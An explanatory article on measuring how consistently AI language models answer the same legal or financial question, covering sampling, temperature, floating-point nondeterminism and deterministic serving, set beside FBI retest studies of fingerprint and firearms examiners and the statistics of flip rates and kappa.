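# Measuring the Repeatability of AI Answers in High-Stakes Advice

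## What repeatability means and why AI answers vary

The repeatability of an AI system is how often it reaches the same conclusion when given the same input again under the same conditions. The idea comes from measurement science. It now matters in practice for AI because people take legal, medical and financial questions to language models, which produce text one small piece at a time. Someone who asks once sees only one of the answers the system might have given.

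Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, give an example from free-speech law. Colorado had stopped releasing the names and addresses of people charged with traffic and alcohol offenses to anyone who wanted to send them advertising. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery program challenged the rule. The researchers asked three leading models of the time which side should win. They asked each model 20 times, using identical text and settings meant to remove randomness. GPT-4o's answers split 12 to 8, Claude 3.5's split 11 to 9, and Gemini 1.5's split 10 to 10.

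A run is one complete answer to one input, started afresh with no memory of earlier answers. A client who asked GPT-4o once would have received a legal analysis that named a winner, with no sign that the next run could name the other side. Careful reading would not have helped much. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave to the competing interests.

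### Repeatability, reproducibility, accuracy and validity

Repeatability is how often conclusions agree when the same examiner or system assesses the same input under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how often conclusions agree when the examiner, the system, the wording or some other condition changes but the case does not. Accuracy is how often a conclusion matches the known truth or an agreed reference answer.

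A system's repeatability can differ greatly from its accuracy. In an invented example, two systems each answer the same tax question four times, and the right answer is 1,000 dollars.

| System | Tax owed in four runs (dollars) | Average | Right answers | Pairs of runs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,300; 1,300; 1,300; 1,300 | 1,300 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| B | 700; 1,000; 1,300; 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 |

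System A is perfectly repeatable and always wrong. System B is right on average, but a client sees only one run. Asking again would soon show that System B's answers vary, but it would never reveal System A's error.

The gap between repeatability and reproducibility can be just as wide. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Nandi (2026) asked seven language models how much of a household's portfolio to hold in stocks, using 800 real household profiles. When the same prompt was entered twice, the recommended share moved by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. When only the client's stated willingness to take risk changed, the share moved by 24 to 35 points in cases where the advice changed. Such shifts would be appropriate if people's views about risk were steady, but in a national US panel, 41% of households gave a different answer to the risk question two years later. Some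 may have changed their minds, but advice that looks steady when a tester repeats the prompt can still vary widely for the same household when its answer to the risk question changes.

Nandi's result also bears on validity, which is whether a score or judgment measures what it is meant to measure. Consistency alone cannot establish validity. A risk question is meant to capture a lasting attitude, and if the answer partly reflects the day the client gave it, a model that turns that answer into the same allocation every time repeats a flaw in its input.

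### Why forensic science began to test its examiners

Forensic scientists learned these distinctions from their mistakes. *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (National Institute of Justice, 2022) describes how the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an American, in May 2004 because its examiners had wrongly matched him to a fingerprint associated with the Madrid train bombings. In 2006 an internal FBI committee concluded that fingerprint comparison was more subjective than, for example, the chemical analysis of seized drugs, and recommended testing examiners and their methods together.

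DNA analysis had meanwhile cast doubt on older techniques. A 2002 FBI review used it to recheck microscopic hair comparisons from criminal cases and found that 11% of the hairs examiners had matched came from different people. The National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) concluded that much forensic evidence reached criminal trials "without any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates, or reliability testing".

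Seven years later, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) turned the criticism into a standard. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) requires studies showing that a method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. PCAST holds that neither experience nor certification can replace such studies. It uses "reliability" for all three properties together, but statisticians often use the word for consistency alone, so a claim that a method is "reliable" may mean only that its results are consistent.

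PCAST accepts only black-box studies as evidence for methods that rest on human judgment. In these studies, researchers give many examiners cases with known answers and record only their conclusions, not how they reached them. The cases must resemble real casework, nobody who deals with the examiners may know the answers, and the researchers must set their analysis plan in advance. To measure repeatability as well, researchers later give the same examiner some of the same cases again, unannounced, as the FBI's fingerprint researchers did.

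For testing purposes, a language model is closer to a fingerprint examiner than to a chemical test for alcohol. PCAST counts a method as objective when its steps are defined in enough detail for an automated system, or a person using little or no judgment, to carry them out. A language model is automated, but nobody has written down the steps it should follow to weigh two legal arguments.

### Percentage agreement and the flip rate

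Percentage agreement is the share of paired decisions that are the same. Its complement, the flip rate, is often more convenient for repeated runs of an AI system. The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs on the same input that reach different conclusions.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the system gives the first with probability q. Two independent runs both give the first answer with probability q², and both give the second with probability (1 − q)². They disagree in the remaining cases, when the first run gives one answer and the second run the other, in either order:

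flip rate = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

With q = 0.9, the flip rate is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so a system that gives the same answer nine times in ten will give different answers in 18% of pairs. With two possible answers, the flip rate is highest at q = 0.5, where it reaches 50%. With more than two, it is 1 minus the sum of the answers' squared probabilities.

On the Colorado question, for example, GPT-4o gave its most common answer in 12 of 20 runs, a stability of 60%. Twenty runs make 190 pairs, and 12 × 8 = 96 of those pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 50.5%. Putting 0.6 into the formula gives only 48%, because 0.6 is an estimate from 20 runs, which makes the result 19/20 of the flip rate. With five runs it would be 4/5, too large an error to ignore.

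Very different systems can have the same average flip rate. If a system answers 90% of questions identically every time and tosses a coin on the rest, its average flip rate is 5%. A system that strays from its usual answer about 2.6% of the time on every question has the same average. With the first system, only clients who ask questions in the other 10% get inconsistent answers. Raw agreement also includes agreement by chance, since two coin tosses match half the time, so statisticians often report kappa, which corrects for this.

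A few matching answers are weak evidence of repeatability. PCAST notes that a study with no errors in 10 independent tests is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%, the upper 95% confidence bound. By the same arithmetic, identical answers in 10 runs are compatible with a minority answer that has a 26% probability, and so with a flip rate of about 38%.

### Sampling and temperature

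Much of the variation is deliberate. At each step a language model computes a score for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score z by the temperature T, which makes a token's probability proportional to exp(z/T). If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 2, the more likely one has an 88% chance of being drawn at T = 1 and a 98% chance at T = 0.5. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most likely token.

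A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so one different random choice early on can change the rest of the answer. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) separates this effect from noise added later, when the model's written advice is translated into numbers. Repeating only the translation five times produced, at the median, about one-tenth as much variation in recommended consumption as repeating the whole process, and about one-quarter as much in recommended stock holdings. Most of the variation therefore arose when the model wrote new advice.

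Users often cannot turn the temperature down. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of factual errors in long conversations, left the GPT models at their default because they offered no temperature setting, and left Gemini 3 at 1.0 because Google strongly recommends that value. Providers also do not always disclose their defaults. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) recorded the sampling settings as unknown for the six commercial services it queried on September 1, 2026.

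Newer models' answers still vary. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) had recent models pick out the main themes in sets of customer comments and scored how much the themes changed between runs, with zero meaning no change. Claude Fable 5, the steadiest eligible model, scored 0.616, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.706. These scores are weak evidence of how often advice would flip, because the paper uses them to promote a rival system and because naming themes leaves more room for variation than picking a winner in a lawsuit.

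### Rounding and shared servers

AI answers can vary even when the temperature is set to zero, which should make them repeatable. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports accuracy differences of up to 15% across ten runs of hosted models configured to be deterministic. The variation starts with how computers add numbers.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

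- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,004 again, which rounds to 1,000.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. Adding it to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

With rounding, the same three numbers can add up to 1,000 or 1,010 depending on the order of addition. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of such sums. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

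Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why the order changes. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result every time. This ruled out a common explanation, that the chip's many processors finish at unpredictable moments and the chip adds their results as they arrive.

Servers process requests from many users together in batches to use their chips efficiently, and the batch size rises and falls with traffic. The software picks the fastest way to divide the work for each size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When one request is alone, two processors share its sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, each processor takes whole requests and adds a + b + c + d from left to right. A user's scores can therefore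 differ in their last digits depending on how many requests other users send at the same time.

Such a difference matters only when the two leading tokens are nearly tied, but a long answer offers many chances for a near-tie. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so 80 distinct texts need not mean 80 different conclusions. Once texts diverge, however, they seldom match again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers produced alone and in batches, and found that they commonly matched for hundreds of tokens but hardly at all after the first difference.

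Like batching, the number and type of graphics chips can alter responses, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) shows that these numerical differences also affect text sampled above temperature zero, because they shift token probabilities. Tokens that are almost certain or almost impossible are least sensitive to them.

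### Unannounced updates

A provider can also change the model itself. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme warn that they cannot guarantee anyone will reproduce their results, because companies continue to develop the commercial models privately. Under the definitions above, an answer that changes after an update is a failure of reproducibility, because the system is no longer the same. A client who gets different answers on Monday and Friday cannot tell whether the model changed in between. A tester can make an update during the test less likely by sending the calls close together. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* made its 200 calls to each service within about three minutes and checked that every reply carried the same model name. For one of the six services, that name was "mistral-large-latest", which is weak evidence that the model stayed the same because such a name can be kept after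 an update.

### Deterministic serving

Thinking Machines Lab also removed the batching effect. Its engineers rewrote the kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics chip, for the three operations in which the order of addition depended on batch size. Each new kernel adds in one fixed order however many requests arrive. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. However, a test job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one.

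Open-source projects adopted the idea within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can be larger under other conditions. Gond and colleagues measured a server handling 11 requests at 931 tokens a second. When just one of the requests required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues reported throughput losses of up to 74%. To reduce the loss, they keep the fast kernels and pad every batch to the same size while the model is generating text, so that the order of addition stays the same.

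These modes are also less deterministic than their names suggest. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define serving as deterministic if every score matches to the last bit whenever the model, configuration, prompt and starting random state are the same. They tested SGLang and its main rival, vLLM, while varying batch size and other routine details of how a server divides its work. The deterministic modes mostly passed on a Llama model, but on a Gemma model every deterministic configuration showed mismatches in every category of test. A mismatch in the last bit need not change a word of the answer, but without an exact match, identical answers are not guaranteed.

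Most people who ask a chatbot for advice probably don't get deterministic serving. SGLang leaves its deterministic mode off by default, and no major commercial provider had built deterministic serving into its general service as of June 2026, according to tianpan.co's *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026). A single engineering blog is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but Gond and colleagues similarly observed in January that deterministic serving was used mostly for debugging and verification.

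Wider adoption would make answers repeat, but close questions would still be close. SGLang can also fix the random draws with a number called a seed, so the same prompt and seed give the same answer even above temperature zero. If a model would favor Colorado in 60% of ordinary runs, one seed could return Colorado every time and another could return the lawyers every time. The flip rate would be zero in both cases, and the client would learn that the question was nearly a toss-up only if someone varied the seed.

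## The FBI's retest of fingerprint examiners

After the Mayfield case, the FBI Laboratory and Noblis, a research contractor, measured how often fingerprint examiners are wrong. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, tested 169 practicing examiners, most of them volunteers, with a median of 10 years' experience. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. One print in each pair was a latent, a mark of the kind people leave by accident at a crime scene, often small or smudged. The other was an exemplar, a cleaner print from a known person. The researchers knew that 520 of the pairs came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. They chose different-finger pairs that were hard to tell apart, mostly by searching an FBI database of 58 million people for similar prints.

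Examiners first saw the latent alone and rated it as usable for an identification, usable only to rule someone out, or of no value. If they rated it as having no value, the software moved on to the next pair. Otherwise, the exemplar appeared and they chose one of three conclusions: identification (the same finger, which the early papers call "individualization"), exclusion (different fingers) or inconclusive. They could not change an answer later.

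The researchers counted wrong identifications as false positives and wrong exclusions as false negatives. They did not count inconclusive answers as errors. They knew whose finger had made each mark, but that does not show whether the mark is clear enough to support a conclusion.

Examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of different-finger pairs with usable latents, a rate of 0.1%, and no two examiners made the same error. False negatives were much more common, at 7.5% of the same-finger pairs that examiners compared. 85% of examiners made at least one false negative, although 65% said they were unaware of having made one since their training.

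### The design of the retest

About seven months later, 72 of the examiners took a second test, which Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) describe in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. Each examiner received 25 pairs that they had already judged in the first test. Nobody told them the pairs were repeats, and none of them knew how they had done the first time. The long gap made it less likely that an examiner would recognize a pair and simply repeat the old answer.

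A purely random selection would have included few errors, so the researchers filled each examiner's test from separate groups:

- Nine different-finger pairs, including any on which the examiner had made a false positive. The rest were random.
- Eleven random same-finger pairs that the examiner had not wrongly excluded.
- Five more same-finger pairs, all of them the examiner's own false negatives if there were enough. Random pairs filled any gaps.

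As a result, false negatives made up 226 of the 1,152 same-finger retests, or about 20%, compared with 6.3% of same-finger decisions in the first test. An overall repeatability figure would mostly reflect these quotas, so the researchers reported the random groups and the errors separately instead of publishing one.

### How often examiners repeated their decisions

The random groups gave these results. "No conclusion" covers inconclusive answers, latents of no value and a few tentative identifications.

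| True source | First decision | Retests | Repeated | Changed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | Identification | 265 | 89.1% | No conclusion 20, exclusion 9 |
| Same finger | No conclusion | 527 | 90.9% | Identification 33, exclusion 15 |
| Different fingers | Exclusion | 470 | 90.6% | No conclusion 44 |
| Different fingers | No conclusion | 175 | 73.1% | Exclusion 47 |

Percentage agreement was 90.3% for same-finger pairs and 85.9% for different-finger pairs, so the flip rates were about 10% and 14%. The paper reports chance-corrected agreement in a supplement because any correction requires assumptions about how examiners would guess.

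The 90.3% somewhat overstates repeatability because that group contains no pairs that the examiner had wrongly excluded the first time. Examiners repeated only 30.1% of those exclusions. Including them at their original share of 6.3% lowers the rate to about 86.5% (0.937 × 90.3% + 0.063 × 30.1%).

In a review of fingerprint studies, R. N. Haber and L. Haber argued that an examiner's performance at one time does not predict their later performance. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2014), in *In response to Haber and Haber*, replied that in the same figures it does so correctly about 90% of the time for same-finger pairs and 86% for different-finger pairs. The reply is right about the average, but decisions were much more repeatable on pairs where examiners had agreed with each other than on pairs where they had not. In the first test, examiners had agreed unanimously on whether to make an identification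 for 257 of the 389 same-finger pairs in the random group. On retest, at least one examiner changed that decision on 2 of those 257 pairs, compared with 44 of the other 132, or one in three.

Examiners could often tell which decisions they were less likely to repeat. They repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated easy or moderate, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult. For exclusions, the figures were 88% and 70%. A difficult comparison is one that lies close to the line between two conclusions. As Hicklin and colleagues explain, a nearly blank print is easy to judge because anyone can see that it supports no conclusion.

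Examiners were only slightly more consistent after a week than after seven months. The first test had sometimes shown an examiner the same latent twice, typically about a week apart. Examiners repeated their decision on whether it was usable for an identification 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% after seven months. Most of the inconsistency therefore appeared within days, so gradual changes in skill or standards can explain only a small part of it. The researchers made this comparison only for the rating of the latent, not for the final conclusion.

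### Errors that recurred

Researchers retested four of the six false positives, three in the main retest and one in a smaller retest of 42 other examiners. None recurred. Two examiners correctly excluded the print this time, and two reached no conclusion. By PCAST's method for error rates, however, no repeats in only four attempts is compatible with a true repeat rate of up to 53%.

The evidence on false negatives is much stronger. Examiners saw 226 of their false negatives again and repeated 68 of them (30.1%). They switched to no conclusion in 111 cases and made the correct identification in only 47. Checking their own work months later would therefore have exposed about 70% of these errors but replaced only 21% with the right answer. Any further benefit depends on how a laboratory handles conflicting decisions.

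From the first test, Ulery and colleagues estimated that a second examiner, working without knowledge of the first decision, would have repeated about 19% of the wrong exclusions, a smaller share than the original examiners repeated on the retest. The 72 examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8% of the same-finger pairs they compared. If someone checked every exclusion, the share of these pairs that ended in a wrong but confirmed exclusion would fall to about 2.7% with self-checking and 1.7% with independent checking.

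Independent checking works better than rechecking by the same examiner partly because some examiners make far more false negatives than others. Someone who has just made one is more likely to be error-prone than a randomly chosen colleague. On the retest, examiners who had not wrongly excluded a pair the first time did so in 3.0% of cases, a tenth of the rate among those who had.

Different examiners still make some of the same errors, because some prints mislead many people. In one same-finger pair with a badly distorted exemplar, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded the match and none identified it. Wrong exclusions made up 5.3% of all decisions on same-finger pairs in the first test. If these errors had been spread randomly across those pairs, two examiners would both have wrongly excluded about 0.3% of them (5.3% squared). Ulery and colleagues reported an actual figure of 0.85%, about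 three times as high.

A repeated answer is still some evidence that the answer is right. In the first test, 86.6% of exclusions were correct. Examiners later repeated about 91% of the correct exclusions and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 exclusions, they would therefore repeat about 78 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, so a repeated exclusion would be correct about 95% of the time. That figure depends on the test's mix of fingerprint pairs. The other 5% are errors that examiners cannot find by repeating their own comparisons, just as rerunning an AI system cannot reveal a mistake it makes every time.

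The 2011 paper suggested that independent checking would have caught every false positive, since no two examiners had made the same one. *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues, 2020) withdrew that general claim. By then, the researchers had found four pairs, across three studies, on which more than one examiner made the same false identification. These pairs show that two examiners can independently make the same false identification, but not how common such errors are in ordinary work, because one of the studies deliberately included pairs that had caused errors before.

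### Borderline prints and personal thresholds

Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to borderline cases. The quality and quantity of detail in prints vary continuously, but an examiner has to choose one of a few conclusions. If the examiner's impression of a print varies slightly from day to day, the conclusion will change only when the print is near the boundary between two conclusions.

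Suppose each latent print has a true quality score out of 100. Examiner A calls a latent usable if it seems to score at least 60, while Examiner B requires 70. On any given day, each examiner's impression is off by −10, −5, 0, +5 or +10 points, with equal probability. A latent with a true score of 62 will seem to score 52, 57, 62, 67 or 72. Examiner A accepts it in three of the five cases and Examiner B in one.

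| True score | A accepts | A's flip rate | B accepts | B's flip rate | A and B disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 60% | 48% | 20% | 32% | 56% |
| 76 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 32% | 20% |
| 90 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The flip rates are 2q(1 − q). The impressions are equally noisy for all three latents, but the noise doesn't affect decisions on the best one. On the latent that scores 62, A and B disagree more often than either changes their own decision, because their thresholds differ.

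In their 2020 paper, Hicklin and colleagues tested this account with real decisions about whether latents were usable. They set aside the latents on which everyone had agreed. For the rest, they measured a latent's quality by the share of other examiners who called it usable. The majority view of those other examiners correctly predicted an examiner's decision 81% of the time. Accuracy rose to 86% when the prediction also took into account how readily that examiner called latents usable, which is evidence that personal thresholds exist.

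Their model also gave a probability for each decision, which they used to calculate an expected flip rate. The actual flip rates in 1,377 retests nearly matched the expected ones. This means that most of the variation the model could not predict came from examiners not repeating their own decisions. The pattern looked similar for identifications and exclusions, but there were too few retests to be as sure.

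A close fit does not prove that the variation comes from examiners' impressions. An examiner might instead see the same details each time but apply a stricter standard on some days, which could produce the same decisions. Black-box studies record only conclusions, so they cannot easily distinguish the two explanations. They also cannot show why thresholds differ, though Hicklin and colleagues list skill, tolerance of risk and bias as possible reasons.

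Some errors also don't fit the borderline explanation well. Of the 29 correct identifications that examiners changed on retest, 9 became exclusions rather than "inconclusive". Examiners' difficulty ratings were good predictors of which correct decisions would change, but they did not predict which false negatives would recur. In the first test, examiners rated 13 of their false negatives very easy or obvious, so these errors look more like misreadings than close calls.

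The number of available answers also affects measured consistency. Examiners repeated 89.7% of their ratings when the retest counted only whether a latent was usable for an identification, and 84.6% when it also separated latents usable only for exclusion from those of no value. In the 2020 paper, 121 examiners judged pairs chosen because people disagreed about them. On a three-level scale, two examiners' conclusions matched 59% of the time and were directly opposed 7% of the time. On a seven-level scale, which had room for answers such as "inconclusive, leaning toward identification", the same judgments matched 40% of the time and were directly opposed 3% of the time. The finer scale showed more disagreements, but many of them were small. Hicklin and colleagues argue that imperfect consistency is partly due to the three-level scale, because examiners can't be expected to answer consistently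 when no option clearly fits.

In an earlier study, the 9 to 15 examiners who judged each of seven fingerprint pairs had all agreed. When 25 to 34 more examiners judged each pair, none of the seven remained unanimous.

### The study published in 2025

The FBI and Noblis repeated the accuracy test with a newer, larger database, which held prints from about 128 million people when they selected the pairs. They were concerned that a bigger database would return more convincing lookalikes and lead to more false identifications. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports that each examiner was assigned 20 same-finger and 80 different-finger pairs without being told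 the proportion.

Examiners made false identifications in 0.2% of responses to different-finger pairs, and the researchers found no evidence of an increase since the first study. One participant made most of these errors. Examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of same-finger pairs, compared with 5.3% in 2011, calculated the same way. No two examiners made the same false identification, but other examiners reproduced 15% of the wrong exclusions.

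These figures measure reproducibility, not repeatability. The FBI's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* lists the study's purpose as measuring accuracy and reproducibility, and describes a one-time data collection with no later retest. The 2025 study therefore cannot show whether examiners have become more consistent with themselves since 2012. The FBI did plan to collect related data in the study. Under the draft instructions for the *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, examiners who reach an identification or exclusion report how surprised they would be if a colleague, checking independently, disagreed. This lets an examiner flag a borderline conclusion without a second test.

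### From the test to casework

The retest measured one step of an examiner's work under unusual conditions, so its percentages do not apply directly to real cases. Some of these conditions probably made examiners look less consistent than they are. The researchers chose hard comparisons and included few obvious ones. Examiners also could not reconsider an answer, whereas in casework they typically have hours or days to catch a mistake. Laboratories may also have a second examiner check the result, so the first decision is not always the one they report.

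Other differences could bias the results in either direction. The examiners did not know they were seeing old pairs, but they knew they were taking a test, which may have made them more careful or more willing to reach a conclusion. The 72 who took the retest had a higher false negative rate in the first test than the other participants (8.8% compared with 6.4%). In a survey, 85% of participants in the first test said its difficulty was similar to that of their casework. However, there is no list of all US examiners from which to draw a representative sample.

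The researchers also designed the test to minimize bias, so it left out most of the context of a real case. Examiners did not learn, for example, that a suspect had confessed or that a colleague had already declared a match. The test therefore cannot show how often such information would change a decision.

A better test would hide the old evidence among new cases. Ulery and colleagues thought this would be ideal but noted that it may be unworkable for laboratories that handle physical evidence, where staff must document everyone who has held an item. CSAFE, a US research center for forensic statistics, has described plans to run test samples through actual laboratory processes without examiners knowing which cases are tests.

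## The firearms study and the dispute over chance agreement

The FBI ran a similar retest of firearms examiners with the Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Iowa, this time using physical evidence. Examiners decide whether a particular gun fired a bullet or a cartridge case, the metal shell that holds the powder. They use a microscope to compare the fine marks on the item with those on one test-fired from the suspect's gun. The researchers concluded that examiners' decisions were highly repeatable. Two outside statisticians concluded the opposite from the same figures, because they disagreed with the researchers about what it means to do better than chance.

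### Bullets in the mail

Monson, Smith and Bajic describe the preparations in *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* (2022). FBI staff fired about 28,250 rounds from three makes of pistol. They chose guns and ammunition that tend to leave few useful marks. Many of the barrels were made one after another, which can make different guns leave similar marks.

Each packet held 15 sets of bullets and 15 sets of cartridge cases. Each set contained one questioned item and two items known to come from one gun. In about a third of the sets, the same gun had fired all three. In the rest, the questioned item came from another gun of the same make and model, so examiners could not rule it out by caliber or design.

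*Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports that examiners completed up to six packets, as their workload allowed. When a packet came back, Ames staff cleaned the items, renumbered the sets and mailed them out again, either to the same examiner or to another. Examiners always received at least one other packet before seeing an old one again.

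Reusing the same items matters because two bullets from one gun can carry different marks. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a laboratory that bought two sets of a proficiency test. Only one set had bullets with marks clear enough for a definite conclusion.

Examiners chose one of six conclusions: identification (the same gun), elimination (different guns), unsuitable for comparison, or inconclusive A, B, or C. Inconclusive A leans toward identification, C leans toward elimination, and B leans neither way.

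### How often examiners repeated their conclusions

The researchers retested 105 examiners. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) gives the counts. For bullets, examiners repeated their conclusion on 758 of 960 matching sets (79.0%) and 1,201 of 1,855 nonmatching sets (64.7%), so the flip rates were 21% and 35%. When two different examiners judged the same set, they agreed on 67.8% of matching sets and only 30.9% of nonmatching ones.

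These are the counts for nonmatching bullets. Each column is a first conclusion and each row a second one.

| Second conclusion | Identification | Inc. A | Inc. B | Inc. C | Elimination | Unsuitable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Inconclusive A | 3 | 52 | 31 | 32 | 20 | 0 | 138 |
| Inconclusive B | 6 | 37 | 341 | 109 | 35 | 13 | 541 |
| Inconclusive C | 2 | 42 | 98 | 284 | 66 | 6 | 498 |
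| Elimination | 6 | 27 | 45 | 53 | 514 | 4 | 649 |
| Unsuitable | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| All | 19 | 158 | 527 | 480 | 640 | 31 | 1,855 |

Examiners changed their conclusion 654 times. In 349 cases they moved between kinds of inconclusive, and in 263 they moved between an inconclusive and a definite conclusion. They went from identification to elimination or the reverse only seven times. The other 35 changes involved "unsuitable".

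### Expected agreement and kappa

Expected agreement is how often two rounds of answers would match if the second had no connection to the first but each answer kept its overall frequency. Examiners chose elimination for 34.5% of the nonmatching bullets in the first round and 35.0% in the second. If the rounds were unconnected, both answers would be elimination in 0.345 × 0.350 = 12.1% of cases. Adding the same product for all six conclusions, in the order of the table, gives:

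expected agreement = 0.0000 + 0.0063 + 0.0829 + 0.0695 + 0.1207 + 0.0002 = 0.28

Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the most that is possible:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.647 − 0.280) / (1 − 0.280) = 0.51

In their 2020 report to the FBI, the researchers compared each examiner's observed and expected agreement. Observed agreement was higher for the great majority of examiners, and a statistical test almost ruled out luck as the explanation. The researchers concluded that "examiners score high in repeatability".

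Dorfman and Valliant replied that exceeding expected agreement is a very low standard, and they gave the example of a light that flashes blue 10% of the time, red 50% and green 40%. A person who cannot see the light but guesses in those proportions will match their own earlier guesses 42% of the time (0.1² + 0.5² + 0.4²). A person who sees 80% of the flashes and guesses the rest will match their own earlier answers about 88% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.8. An examiner whose observed agreement exceeds expected agreement has done better than the person who cannot see the light. Jacob Cohen, who introduced kappa in 1960, called it "trivial" to know only that agreement is better than chance.

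The critics are right that agreement above chance shows only that examiners respond to the marks on the bullets, not that they do so consistently enough for a criminal trial. Dorfman and Valliant suggest that observed agreement below 90%, or a kappa below 0.8, is reason to question the method. Very few examiners reached a kappa of 0.8 in any version of the analysis.

### One table or 105

The kappa of 0.51 pools the decisions of all 105 examiners as if one person had made them. Averaged over individual examiners, observed agreement on nonmatching bullets was 63.4% and expected agreement was 55.8%. Kappa calculated from those averages is 0.17.

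The gap arises because examiners have different habits. Suppose one examiner calls every set inconclusive, another eliminates every set, and both judge the same number of sets. Neither ever changes an answer, so their combined table shows 100% observed agreement, 50% expected agreement and a perfect kappa of 1, although neither has distinguished one set from another.

Real examiners differ in a similar way. In an earlier Ames study, when the marks did not correspond well enough, 44% of examiners called the result an elimination, 21% called it inconclusive and 35% used both. Some laboratories forbid eliminations that rest only on fine marks. Part of the 0.51 therefore reflects stable differences in habit and policy. An evaluator who combined several AI models in one table could inflate kappa in the same way.

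### When nearly all answers are the same

The lower figure has a problem too, because every set in the table has the same right answer, elimination. An examiner who gave that answer every time would have an expected agreement of 100%, and kappa would be zero divided by zero. If an examiner judges 18 nonmatching sets (about the average in the study) twice, and correctly eliminates 17 each time but calls a different set inconclusive in each round, observed agreement is 89% but kappa is −0.06.

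This makes a kappa of 0.8 a harsh standard for individual examiners. When the researchers counted all inconclusives as one answer, average expected agreement on nonmatching bullets was 77.0%. At that level, a kappa of 0.8 requires 95.4% observed agreement, so an examiner with 18 sets could not change any answers.

Medical advice from an AI system could produce the same effect. In an invented example, two systems each answer 100 questions twice, and each answer is either "see a doctor soon" or "go to the emergency room".

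| System | Both "soon" | One of each | Both "emergency" | Agreement | Expected | Kappa | Gwet's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 6 | 47 | 94% | 50% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B | 94 | 6 | 0 | 94% | 94.2% | −0.03 | 0.94 |

Both systems have the same flip rate, but by kappa, one is excellent and the other is slightly worse than chance. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, often called AC1, that avoids this problem. It has the same form as kappa, but its expected agreement is the sum of p(1 − p) over all possible answers, divided by the number of possible answers minus one, where p is each answer's average share. When one answer dominates, this expected agreement becomes small, whereas kappa's becomes large. For the nonmatching bullets, Gwet's coefficient is 0.59.

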